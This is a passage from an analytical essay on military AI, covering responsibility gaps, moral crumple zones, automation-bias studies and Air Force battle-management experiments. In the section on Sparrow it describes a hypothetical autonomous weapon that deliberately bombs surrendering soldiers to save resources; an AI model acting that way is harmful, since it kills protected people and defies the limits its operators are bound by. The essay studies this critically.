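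Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, wanted to run the Vietnam war on data, and the armed forces measured progress by counting enemy dead. Troops came to regard anyone in a conical hat or loose black clothes as a potential enemy. Wayne Smith, an American medic, recalled "a real incentivizing of death".

However, the killers in all these cases were human, and their feelings did not stop them. Many of the soldiers in Vietnam were also frightened and angry, so it is hard to isolate the effect of dispassion. The body count is better evidence that a bad objective does more damage when the people carrying it out have little reason or opportunity to question it. An ethical governor would not have helped much, because it applies whatever categories it is given. If the software labels everyone in black clothes a combatant, an attack on any of them will pass its check for civilians.

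Renic and Schwarz also quote Barack Obama on the American drone programme. He said the machinery "started becoming too easy", and that he had to impose reforms to remind everyone involved that "this isn't target practice". Autonomy was not the cause, since the operators were human, but it took a person to notice that killing had become routine and be troubled by it.

### Doubting an alarm

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet early-warning system Oko reported that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles. Arab News' *As AI enters warfare, who is responsible when machines get it wrong?* describes how the duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, broke protocol and refused to report the attack as confirmed. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve hundreds or thousands of missiles. Oko had mistaken sunlight on clouds for launches. Petrov said 30 years later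 that if he had passed the report up, "nobody would have said a word against it". Arab News credits him with preventing a nuclear strike, but nobody can know whether he did, since his superiors would still have had to decide how to respond.

Petrov's reasoning was a prediction that a machine could in principle also make. Suppose an attack and a sensor fault were equally likely that night, one attack in 1,000 would begin with five missiles, and one fault in ten would look like five missiles. A warning of five missiles would then be 100 times as likely to come from a fault as from an attack. But somebody would have had to build that comparison into the system beforehand, and Oko's designers evidently had not.

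The effect of Petrov's stake in the outcome is harder to judge. His horror of nuclear war may have made him look for a reason to distrust the alarm, but fear for his country could just as easily have made him report it at once.

Pfaff describes a case from Iraq in which no one questioned the software enough. Some American units used a program that recommended the safest route for a convoy from records of past attacks. Convoys had stopped using one road because it was too dangerous, so it had no recent attacks on record and looked safe to the program. The program recommended it, and soldiers died there. Anyone who expected to travel in the convoy had good reason to ask why the road had no recent attacks, but their stake in the outcome did not prevent the mistake.

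In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes his own mistake. In August 2009 he was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, 20 hours into a 27-hour firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, but they fired at the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his.

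He thinks AI might have changed the outcome by combining the sensor feeds and flagging contradictions, but that letting it make the decision would be wrong. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to confuse them. On the ground, he argues, soldiers have to infer intent from context, which machines cannot do. His story is weak evidence for this, because the soldiers in it were exhausted, had already taken casualties, and inferred wrongly in those conditions. Arkin could use the same story to support his own argument. Ramos did use good judgement in owning up to the error about the location at once.

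### Average errors and rare refusals

In Human Rights Watch's *‘Killer Robots’ Threaten Human Rights During War, Peace* (2025), Bonnie Docherty, a senior adviser at the organisation, concedes that soldiers and police officers often commit egregious violations but says replacing them with machines would be worse. If the test is how many innocent people die, nobody has the figures needed to judge whether she is right.

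In a hypothetical war, an army attacks 10,000 targets. Soldiers choose wrongly 2 per cent of the time and machines 1 per cent, and each mistake kills three civilians. Using machines therefore saves 300 lives. But if soldiers would refuse one order to kill 500 people that machines would carry out, using soldiers saves 200 more lives overall. If soldiers would refuse such an order in only one war out of five, using machines saves 200 more lives per war on average. Any massacres that soldiers commit without orders would strengthen the case for machines.

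Comparisons based on recorded errors will tend to understate what human soldiers contribute, since investigators can try to count mistaken strikes but cannot count the orders a government never gave because it expected its troops to refuse.

The average also doesn't show how errors cluster. Common Dreams' *Humanity's Final Arms Race* (2021) compares human error to mailing a letter and algorithmic error to tweeting, because one targeting algorithm may control many weapons. Suppose 1,000 soldiers each make one decision a day and are wrong 2 per cent of the time, independently of one another. They make about 20 mistakes a day and seldom more than 35. Now suppose 1,000 drones share software that is always right except on one day in 100, when it misreads a new situation and every drone makes the same mistake. The drones average only ten mistakes a day, but they make 1,000 on the day the software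 fails.

Engineers can correct a fault in a shared algorithm in every drone at once, which no army can do with its soldiers. Soldiers' mistakes are not really independent either. In Vietnam, pressure to report a high body count pushed many units toward the same mistakes. But an army that relies on a single algorithm needs a way to stop all its weapons quickly, even if the algorithm's average error rate is low.

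### Can restraint be a rule?

Some kinds of restraint are easy to write as rules. A hospital has a fixed location, so software can keep bombs away from it more reliably than a tired pilot can. Pfaff gives a harder example, in which soldiers hunting an insurgent storm a room and some children run towards them holding knives. In a Sikh village, the soldiers might know that the knives are symbolic daggers, and might see from the way the children run that they are playing. To write a rule for this, a programmer would have to foresee all of these circumstances.

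Pfaff relates this to the frame problem, the difficulty of working out which parts of a large body of knowledge are relevant to a particular case. He was writing in 2020, and language models now contain much of the background knowledge he had in mind, so a machine might be able to recognise the game. Doing so from a moving camera, in the second before somebody fires, is much harder.

An army could instruct its robots to show mercy, for example by sparing enemies who are bathing, and they would comply more consistently than Graves and his sergeant did. But the army would have to think of the case first, and it could withdraw the instruction whenever sparing people became inconvenient. The same is true of a rule against firing on crowds. Arkin's design lets operators override some constraints. They can have good reasons to do so, such as when the enemy fires from inside a mosque and the building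 loses its legal protection, but the governor could not check whether the person overriding it had such a reason.

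## If machines have no preferences, who answers for what they do?

The second part of the case for human judgement is about responsibility. If a machine has no preferences, the ranking of outcomes it applies came from people, and those people answer for the result. Automation lets one ranking govern the use of far more force than before, so the people who supply it have more to answer for.

The middle step of the argument is the strongest. In the headquarters that struck everything scored above 0.9, one decision determined what happened to 1,000 candidates a day. The first step is weaker, because a false prediction can make a strike go wrong even when the ranking is sound. Sometimes nobody consciously supplied a ranking, as when the designers of the convoy agent left the villagers out of its objective.

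The conclusion also conflates how much harm people ought to answer for with how much of it anyone can fairly answer for. The first can grow without the second growing.

### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap is a harm for which nobody can fairly be held responsible, because nobody controlled or could foresee what the machine did. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the idea that people are responsible only for what they know about and control. This is easy to apply to ordinary products. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible, because everybody knows what candles do, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

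Machines that learn do not fit this arrangement. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that records what each stretch of ground looks like and how hard it was to cross, and uses these records to choose its route. The rover falls into a hole, though the operator gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can say that the method was sound and that the rover acted on experience it gained after landing. Matthias thinks neither is to blame, and that the same will be true of more and more machines. Nobody can directly read what a neural network has learned, and a system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors to improve.

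Adding a human supervisor does not always help. One of Matthias's examples is software that looks for lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist. If an expert were there to check each diagnosis, nobody would need the software. Similarly, if an army buys a weapon because it reacts faster than people can, having a person check each action would remove that advantage.

Armies already hold commanders responsible for shells that fall wide, because the commanders knew roughly how many would. A commander who knows that 5 per cent of a system's targets will be wrong can likewise answer for accepting that rate. Matthias therefore dismisses statistics too quickly when he says that knowing how often a machine performs well does not settle who is responsible when it doesn't. The responsibility gap arises when the error rate turns out to be much higher than expected and nobody could have known.

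### Programmer, commander and machine

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) describes a weapon that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their arms. The weapon has not malfunctioned or misidentified them, but it may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asks who should face one when the weapon does it.

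**The programmer** may have warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case the army took on the risk. More importantly, an autonomous system can make choices that its programmers did not predict or encourage. Sparrow compares blaming programmers for those choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

Sparrow accepts that a commander who sends a merely unpredictable weapon into battle should answer for it, as he would for artillery. But if the weapon really chooses its own targets, Sparrow argues, the commander's orders influence what it does without determining it, and punishing him for its choice would be unfair.

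**The machine** cannot take the blame because nobody can punish it. Sparrow assumes that punishment must make the offender suffer, and that it must be the kind of suffering that would make us feel we had wronged the machine if we punished it by mistake. A machine that could suffer like this would be a moral person, so losing it in battle would be as bad as losing a soldier. That would defeat much of the purpose of building it.

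Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who make real decisions but are too young to answer fully for them. He holds that a war can be just only if someone can be responsible for the deaths in it, since we owe this to the enemy and to the families of the dead. He concludes that using these weapons is unfair either to the people they kill or to the officer who takes the blame.

### Does a lack of preferences close the gap?

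Sparrow's responsibility gap arises only if machines have "internal states that function as ends", which means something close to preferences. If a device has little or no autonomy, he says, responsibility lies with whoever put it in position. So if machines have no preferences, Sparrow's own account supports the view that people answer for what the machines do.

Sparrow applied this reasoning to a case in Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026). In July 2026 a Russian drone guided by AI killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. Sparrow doubted that it was fully autonomous, because people had chosen fuel tanks as the type of target, picked the petrol station and launched the drone. Moffett (2026), in *Faster, not wiser*, thinks that treating all fuel canisters as targets probably amounts to a war crime. If Moffett is right, the wrong was a choice that people made, and investigators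 could in principle find out who made it.

Matthias's responsibility gap does not close in the same way. It depends on people losing the ability to control and predict what a machine does, which can happen with a machine that wants nothing, such as the Mars rover. If machines have no preferences, it follows at most that the machine cannot answer for the harm. There may still be no person who can.

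Pfaff concedes that a system can do unjustified harm even when its developer, manufacturer and operator have all acted properly. He worries that if armies can blame machines for such harm, they will have a reason to use them more and to blame them even when a person was at fault. He fears that the law of war could then go unenforced and eventually stop being law.

### The moral crumple zone

In practice, institutions often find somebody to blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) describes how responsibility can fall on a person who had little control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator.

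Airline pilots are an example. Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) points out that software flies a modern aircraft most of the time, but US regulations make the pilots responsible at all times. The Observer lists other people Elish had in mind, including the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the safety driver in an Uber test car.

A targeting analyst could easily end up in this position. At the September 2026 congressional hearing that Oliverio reported, the Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn said that the person who makes the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," she said. It does, however, show who approved the recommendation.

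The responsibility gap, in which nobody is responsible, can lead to the crumple zone, in which the wrong person is held responsible. When a government is under pressure to explain a disaster that nobody controlled, the operator is the easiest person to blame.

Elish's point does not excuse every operator, because it concerns people with limited control. An analyst who can see a child on the screen and still approves the strike has enough control to deserve blame.

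### The duty not to use what you cannot predict

Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, argues that AI creates no responsibility gap unless institutions allow one. A rifle has no intentions either, yet people are still held responsible for shootings. The law requires commanders to foresee the effects of their weapons reasonably well. A commander who cannot understand how a system will behave in a given setting may not use it there, and is at fault if he does. Matthias's unpredictable machine therefore leaves no gap, because whoever chose to use it is to blame.

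Filler compares this with the US Navy, where a captain loses her command if her ship collides with another through negligence, even if she was asleep at the time. She was not steering, but she had trained the crew and set the watch. Filler wants a similar rule for AI, under which a commander who cannot explain when and why a system is reliable has not earned the authority to delegate lethal action to it.

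This answer works well when the commander could have found out. It works less well when the developer keeps the training data secret, or when a ministry issues the system and the commander cannot realistically refuse it. And no weapon is perfectly predictable. Pfaff offers a more practical standard, that where operators cannot intervene, commanders should use a system only if they can trust it to do at least as well as human soldiers. But a system that meets this standard will still kill some people wrongly, and the commander who chose it may have done nothing wrong.

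Filler also argues that refusing to use AI can be a moral failure. If a well-constrained system would kill fewer civilians than a slower human process, a commander who avoids the system to keep his conscience clear accepts deaths he could have prevented.

### Commanders and states in law

The American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told senators in 2026 that "humans make decisions" and that the Pentagon follows the law. Lyngaas (2026), in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, notes that the law makes commanders responsible for decisions to kill but puts no explicit limit on where they may use AI in the kill chain.

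Criminal law offers only a limited way to hold commanders responsible. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, a military commander can be guilty of crimes by forces under his control if he "knew or, owing to the circumstances at the time, should have known" about them and failed to act. The rule was written with human subordinates in mind. A machine cannot form criminal intent, so when it kills the wrong people, there may be no crime for the commander to have known about.

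*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) adds that a commander may authorise a system long before it attacks and then deny knowing what it would do. Prosecutors could argue that he should have known, but the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal's ruling on General Tihomir Blaškić weighs against that argument. Castellanos-Jankiewicz similarly calls for rules that do not depend on individual human intent.

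The state is easier to hold responsible. Under Article 4 of the international rules on state responsibility, the acts of a state's organs, including its army, count as the state's own, so it doesn't matter whether a soldier or a program picked the target. But the state must have broken a rule, and a reasonable mistake about a target may not break one. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed "war torts", under which states would answer for harm from autonomous weapons even where no individual committed a crime.

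State responsibility would at least give victims someone to claim compensation from, though they might not get an answer quickly. Trumbull (2026) argues in *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict* that this body of law is poorly suited to giving the public the clarity it wants straight after an attack kills civilians. Compensation paid by the state also does little to deter the officer or contractor whose carelessness caused the harm.

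### Can logs make people more accountable?

Filler's most original argument is that AI can make it easier to hold people to account. Human decisions under stress have always been opaque. An officer may not remember why he thought a car was hostile, or may improve the story afterwards. Software can record what information it had, which options it rejected, what the analyst saw and how long she looked at it. Filler cautions that this record is only evidence, which somebody else must still use to hold a commander to account.

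A log might show that an analyst approved a target after four seconds, and that she had approved 80 others in the previous hour. This would help both her and the investigators, because it would show that the pace left her no time to check. But investigators cannot always tell from a log why the software gave a target a high score. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who testified at the September hearing, said it can be difficult to reconstruct how a complex system reached a recommendation.

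Someone also has to keep records and review them. Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, reports that when asked about civilian deaths in Iraq in 2024, the Pentagon said it was not possible to determine whether its forces had used AI in the strikes. According to Oliverio, the Pentagon's inspector general found in 2026 that the department had lost or reassigned staff who worked on civilian harm and had stopped funding a platform for managing data about it. So far the American record gives little support to Filler's hope, though it supports his claim that gaps come from institutional choices.

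Logs could even worsen the crumple zone problem, because investigators who start from them will find the analyst first. Logs record the analyst's click to the second, while the decision to leave a certain kind of vehicle out of the training data may survive only in a contractor's old emails.

### One strike, seven hands

Suppose an army uses software to find mobile rocket launchers in drone video. At harvest time, the software gives a lorry carrying irrigation pipes a score of 0.93. An analyst confirms the target, a commander orders the strike, and five farm workers die.

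The data supplier had sold the developer images taken only in winter, when few farm lorries were on the roads. The developer mentioned in an annex that it had not tested the software on farm vehicles. The software could flag unfamiliar objects, but the integrator, the contractor who connected it to the army's screens, left the flag off the display to save space. A staff officer set the threshold at 0.9 after reading the winter test results.

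| Hand | What they could know | What they could change | What law reaches them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | All the images were from winter | Which images it sold and how it described them | Mainly its contract |
| Developer | It had not tested farm vehicles | Training, tests and warnings | Contract, and possibly product liability |
| Integrator | The display hid a warning | What the analyst saw | Contract, and possibly product liability |
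| Threshold-setter | The test results, and that the harvest had begun | The threshold | Duty of precaution, military discipline |
| Analyst | The score and a minute of video | This one nomination | Duty of precaution, military discipline |
| Commander | The analyst's advice and her workload | Whether to strike, and the pace of work | Duty of precaution, command responsibility, dismissal |
| State | Most of this, if it had asked | Purchasing, testing, staffing and rules | Duty to review new weapons, state responsibility |

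In the winter tests, 95 of every 100 lorries that scored above 0.9 were launchers, but during the harvest only 75 were. The man who set the threshold had accepted 5 wrong strikes in 100 and got 25. He clearly answers for the 5 he accepted. Whether he answers for the other 20 depends on whether he should have read the annex or asked what season the images came from. So even the person who supplied the ranking may not answer for most of the wrong strikes.

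The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* says that responsibility becomes harder to assign when people and machines share a task. In this case, each participant had part of the explanation. The supplier knew what season the images were from, and the person who set the threshold knew that the harvest had begun, but the two never spoke. The law of war applies most directly to the soldiers, who knew less about the fault than anyone else involved, while the companies knew the most.

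Probably none of the seven would be criminally liable. ICRC's *Contemporary accomplices?* (2026) considers whether providers of AI targeting systems could be accomplices to war crimes under the Rome Statute. The statute generally requires an accomplice to act for the purpose of facilitating the crime. Here there was probably no war crime to assist, since everyone believed the lorry was a launcher.

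The state is in the best position to prevent the next such strike. It could have insisted on summer images, tested the display and refused to buy the system until the contractors fixed it. International law requires states to review new weapons before using them, and *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that states have affirmed in treaty talks that accountability cannot pass to machines. Neither rule specifies which of the other six should answer to the state.

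Filler would divide responsibility among developers, operators, commanders and states according to their authority. That is sensible, but his list leaves out the integrator, who hid the warning in this case. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) would instead hold the military unit as a whole accountable. This suits cases where no individual had all the relevant information, but the supplier, developer and integrator are all outside the unit.

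### Liable, blameworthy or in control

Much of the disagreement comes from using "responsible" to mean three different things. A person is liable if the law or the military can make them bear the consequences. They are blameworthy if they knew or should have known better and could have acted otherwise. They are in control if they can change what happens. The captain who was asleep when the ships collided is liable, even though she was not in control at that moment. She is blameworthy only if she prepared her crew badly.

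Suppose a commander spends five hours a day reviewing strikes. Before his headquarters gets AI, he reviews 5 a day, spends an hour on each, and 4 per cent are wrong. With AI, he reviews 60 a day, spends five minutes on each, and 2 per cent are wrong.

| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes he signs for each day | 5 | 60 |
| Time to review each one | 60 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Share that are wrong | 4% | 2% |
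| Wrong strikes in ten days | 2 | 12 |

If he is liable for every strike he signs, he now answers for six times as many mistakes, with a twelfth of the time to catch each one. Whether he is more blameworthy depends on who set the pace. If he asked for 60 strikes a day, he chose to review them less carefully. If his superiors demanded that pace, much of the blame is theirs, even though he signed the orders.

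Automation therefore increases people's liability, provided that the rules keep holding whoever signs liable, but it does not give them more control over what they answer for. Filler describes how senior leaders can make this worse by claiming that they knew too little about a system, which pushes accountability down the ranks. He uses the term "moral car wash" for the wider temptation to treat a machine's output as moral cover.

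### Schwarz's objection

The political theorist Elke Schwarz (2026) argues in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* that work on "responsible AI" focuses mostly on making systems comply with the law, and so neglects what is ethical. She traces "responsibility" to the Latin for pledging something in return. On her account, being responsible means answering to the people affected by force, and treating them as human beings rather than data points. She would ask whether current practice is likely to lead to a more violent future, rather than how to make weapons comply with the law.

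The commander is worried because, by her figures, each strike is half as likely to be wrong as before, but the army attacks twelve times as many targets and so makes six times as many mistakes. Lawyers could approve all 60 strikes, the logs could be complete, and an inquiry into any one strike might find nothing to criticise. Yet no one reviewing individual strikes would consider whether the army should attack this many targets and accept the additional mistakes.

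Her question is much harder to answer than the legal one. The extra strikes might shorten the war, or make the government more willing to start the next one, and nobody can tell from the record of a single headquarters. Her question doesn't replace the legal one, because the farm workers' families would still want to know who left the warning off the screen. But it has to go to someone with the authority to reduce the number of strikes, which neither the analyst nor the integrator has.

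## How well do people judge when a machine recommends?

The commander who approves 60 strikes a day has five minutes to review each one. The value of his review depends on how many wrong recommendations he catches and how many right ones he rejects.

Suppose a system is right in 90 of 100 cases. One reviewer catches half of its 10 errors and wrongly rejects 5 per cent of its correct recommendations, so she lets 5 errors through and rejects 4.5 correct recommendations. Another reviewer rejects just as many correct recommendations but catches only a tenth of the errors, so he lets 9 through.

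| Reviewer | Errors let through | Correct cases lost | Share of approved cases that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 | 0 | 10% |
| Catches half the errors | 5 | 4.5 | 5.5% |
| Catches a tenth of the errors | 9 | 4.5 | 9.5% |

Using the weaker reviewer may be worse than having no reviewer. If the cases are vehicles, *B* is again the gain from hitting a hostile one and *C* the loss from hitting a civilian one. For every wrong strike he prevents, he blocks 4.5 right ones, so he helps only if *C* is more than 4.5 times *B*. The strict commander, who sets *C* at 9*B*, should therefore keep him, but the lenient commander, who sets it at 2*B*, would do better without him.

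Review also becomes harder to justify as the system improves. If the system is right in 99 of 100 cases and the better reviewer works as before, she would catch the one error half the time and reject about five correct recommendations. Even the strict commander would then do slightly better without her, unless she learned to reject fewer correct ones.

### Why people trust machines too much or too little

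Automation bias can lead a person to act on a machine's bad advice (an error of commission) or fail to act because the machine raised no alarm (an error of omission). The opposite fault, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's recommendation more than the evidence warrants. A single mistake does not prove either bias or aversion, because an analyst who follows a system that is usually right will sometimes follow it when it is wrong, and she may have had no way of knowing that it was.

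One reason people defer to a machine is that they lack independent evidence. An analyst who sees only a score and the video that produced it has little else to judge the machine's answer by. Time pressure and heavy workloads also encourage deference, because checking a recommendation takes longer than accepting it. Ringquist and Thompson (2026) warn in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases* that officers with too much data may prefer a prompt recommendation to a slower check. In Gaza, Israeli officers reportedly approved some targets in about 20 seconds.

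A good record can also make people careless. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review of earlier experiments, which found that people made more errors of this kind with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. So the better reviewer in the example might no longer catch even half the errors once the system reached 99 per cent accuracy.

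How much people rely on a machine also depends on their trust in it and their confidence in themselves. According to research cited in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), people become wary of a normally reliable system after they have seen it fail. People who doubt their own ability rely on machines more. They may also blame themselves for a poor system's mistakes and then rely on it even more.

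Overreliance on automation contributed to two accidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to faults in the Patriot's automated tracking and in its system for telling friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles. The established practice was to use the automated settings by default, which made it easier for a wrong classification to lead to a launch. That practice was an organisational choice, so it would be unfair to blame the crews alone for the overreliance.

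The usual example of the opposite fault, rejecting a machine's output when it is correct, is the cruiser USS Vincennes. On 3 July 1988, while fighting Iranian gunboats, the ship shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner, and that the crew rejected this under extreme stress. The US Navy's investigation gave a slightly different account, in which the ship's recordings showed the aircraft climbing but members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them. On that version, the crew expected an attack and misread correct data, rather than considering the system's identification and rejecting it.

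### Nine thousand people and an aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries to find out how much people's familiarity with AI affects their reliance on it. The samples represented the whole adult population in Australia, Britain, France, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United States, but only city-dwellers in China and Russia.

Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and judged whether each belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's, using features such as the shape of the tail. They practised on five pictures with no time limit and learned after each whether they had been right. In the next ten rounds, they had a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds, and part of the aircraft was hidden.

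In all but about one in nine rounds, a "team member" offered an identification after the participant answered, and she could change her answer or keep it. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested and trained, and whether the advice was correct.

People changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. In a statistical model, the chance of switching after AI advice was 20 per cent for those with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn explain this pattern as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

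The rise from 20 to 25 per cent does not by itself show that anyone was relying on AI too much (automation bias). About half of the advice was correct, so many of those who switched were right to do so.

Horowitz and Kahn also looked at how people who had done badly during practice switched their answers. Of the switches that either corrected a mistake or introduced one, the share that were corrections rose from about 50 per cent among those with the least background in AI to nearly 70 per cent among those with the most. Knowing more about AI seems to have helped these people judge when to follow a recommendation.

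People were most likely to change their answer when the advice came from a fully trained human analyst, but when the adviser was still in training, they preferred the algorithm. Those who distrusted AI in general took little notice of how well the algorithm had been tested.

On average, participants got 53 per cent of the practice pictures right, barely better than guessing. Many therefore had almost no evidence of their own to weigh against the advice. Those who got every practice picture right switched their answers after AI advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who got none right.

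### Cadets at West Point

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to cadets at West Point, the US Military Academy. They invited all 529 cadets on a compulsory course in international relations, and 236 completed the survey for a tiny amount of course credit. The researchers compared them with 702 people from the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university.

The test for automation bias used only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice themselves.

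| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Practice pictures identified correctly | 52% | 77% |
| Background in AI, on a scale from 0 to 1 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Rounds recorded as following wrong AI advice | 143 of 1,592 (9.0%) | 20 of 516 (3.9%) |
| Rounds recorded as rejecting correct AI advice | 718 of 1,592 (45.1%) | 229 of 516 (44.4%) |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |

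The last row is the best measure of automation bias because it covers only rounds with wrong advice and allows for differences in age, sex, practice scores, trust in AI and background in AI. The percentages two rows above it are shares of all rounds counted, including those with correct advice, in which nobody could have made this mistake. The estimates in the last row are fairly rough, but their 95 per cent confidence intervals, 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for the public and 4.4 to 12.1 per cent for the cadets, do not overlap.

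The figures for rejecting correct advice are doubtful. Kahn and colleagues say they counted rounds in which the advice contradicted the participant's first answer. But 702 people with five easy rounds each, and AI advice in four rounds out of nine, would give about 1,560 easy rounds with AI advice in total, close to the 1,592 they counted. So they seem to have included people who already agreed with the advice and had nothing to change.

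If about half of the advice was correct, the 718 "rejections" would mean the public rejected correct advice about 90 per cent of the time. It is much more likely that many people's first answers were already right. The study therefore gives little support to its conclusions that aversion is far more common than automation bias and that cadets are as prone to aversion as everyone else.

The cadets also paid more attention to how well tested the adviser was. They switched in 8.5 per cent of cases when it had undergone extensive testing and in 4.6 per cent when it had not, while for the public the two figures were almost the same. (These rates are about half of those in the study's summary statistics, which put switching at 14 per cent for cadets and 23 per cent for the public. The study does not explain the difference, but cadets switched less on either measure.)

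Kahn and colleagues interpret this as well-calibrated trust. The cadets responded sensibly to what the researchers told them, but the description had no connection with accuracy, because the advice was equally likely to be wrong either way. If an officer relies on a supplier's claims about testing, their trust will be well calibrated only if those claims are honest.

### Did training make the difference?

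West Point teaches all its cadets about AI. They were more likely than the public to find it exciting, but more cautious about its accuracy. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than people, while among the public, agreement exceeded disagreement by about 27 percentage points.

The researchers think military education probably helped the cadets resist wrong advice, but they acknowledge that they cannot prove it. In their statistical model, differences in AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice, which gives some reason for doubt.

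Other explanations are possible. West Point selects its students. The cadets all attended an American academy, while the comparison group came from nine countries. Fewer than half of those invited took part, and they may have been the more conscientious ones. The public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become familiar. The cadets were much better at the task before anyone gave them advice, although in the model, differences in practice scores did not predict mistakes either. An academy could test the value of training more directly by randomly assigning cadets to take a course on automation bias before or after the experiment.

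The experiment also does not settle how officers would behave in combat, because the cadets' mistakes could not kill anyone and no commander was waiting for their answers. It could detect only errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, because participants could not change an answer when the adviser was silent.

The task also involved prediction more than judgement in the narrower sense, and the researchers did not say how bad a mistake would be. Yet someone who thinks it far worse to shoot down a friendly aircraft than to miss an enemy one should be quick to accept "friendly", even from a mediocre adviser, and slow to accept "enemy".

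### The Air Force's planning experiments

The US Air Force has tested AI on a more complicated task in a series of experiments called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. Software developers have about two weeks to build tools for battle managers, the people who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. In DASH 3, held in September 2025, AI tools reportedly produced plans 90 per cent faster than people, with 97 per cent of the AI plans valid, compared with 48 per cent of the human ones.

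The Air Force's own claim is narrower. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), a public affairs article, quotes the programme's director, Colonel John Ohlund, as saying that the recommendations were "up to 90% faster". The 97 per cent figure is the best tool's score. Seven teams took part, and the article doesn't give scores for the other six. People took about 19 minutes to produce their plans.

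"Valid" meant "viable and tactically valid", but the article does not explain what test a plan had to pass or who marked it. It also does not give the number of participants or plans, so readers cannot tell how much of the difference was due to chance. The reported speeds do not quite match either, because a tool that takes under a minute, as Ohlund says these did, saves about 95 per cent of 19 minutes.

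Ohlund himself urged caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately gave people unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a drifting Navy vessel, and put them under stress. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People and machines received the same 20 or so pages of briefing, but the people often forgot what was in it. The company behind the best tool had reorganised all the data beforehand so that its software could use it.

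These conditions favoured the machine, although a real crisis might favour it in the same way. None of the tools was ready for operational use. Producing options is also only one of 13 steps the Air Force identifies in making an executable plan.

The software did less well in DASH 2, a few weeks earlier, when the task was to match weapons to targets. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), the tools produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while people took 16 minutes to produce three. But Major General Robert Claude said that not all of the tools' plans would have worked, and that the mistakes were subtle. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* gives the example of a tool that proposed infrared-guided weapons without properly accounting for the weather.

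The Air Force's account of the same event, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (Henley, 2025), says the software was about as accurate as people. One tool's recommendations were valid 70 per cent of the time, and the article says a single adjustment would have raised this above 90 per cent. Two of the suppliers each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour.

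That is about 300 solutions to each problem. If 70 per cent were valid, 90 of the 300 would not work, and a battle manager who spent one minute checking each would need five hours. In practice she would look only at the few that the software ranked highest. She would then need to know about sensors and weather to notice if the top one called for the wrong sensor, and the tool is supposed to make that kind of expertise unnecessary.

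In DASH 1, battle managers first worked through a scenario unaided and then used software tools on similar ones, according to AFCEA, an association for military communications. The Air Force claims that the tools made planning seven times as fast without adding mistakes, Breaking Defense reports. Since the battle managers used the tools second, practice may explain part of the gain.

Henley's accounts of DASH 2 and 3 do not report how often operators accepted an invalid plan or rejected a valid one. In them, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who began DASH 3 as a sceptic, described some of the software's plans as "about 80% solutions" and said that they had increased her trust in it. Her increased trust could be well calibrated or the start of automation bias, and only a record of the plans she accepted would settle the question.

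Reports of later events do not supply the missing information. After a follow-up in May 2026, Ohlund told DefenseScoop that analysis was continuing but decisions had become significantly faster. ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* gives no figures for speed or accuracy.

### Losing practice

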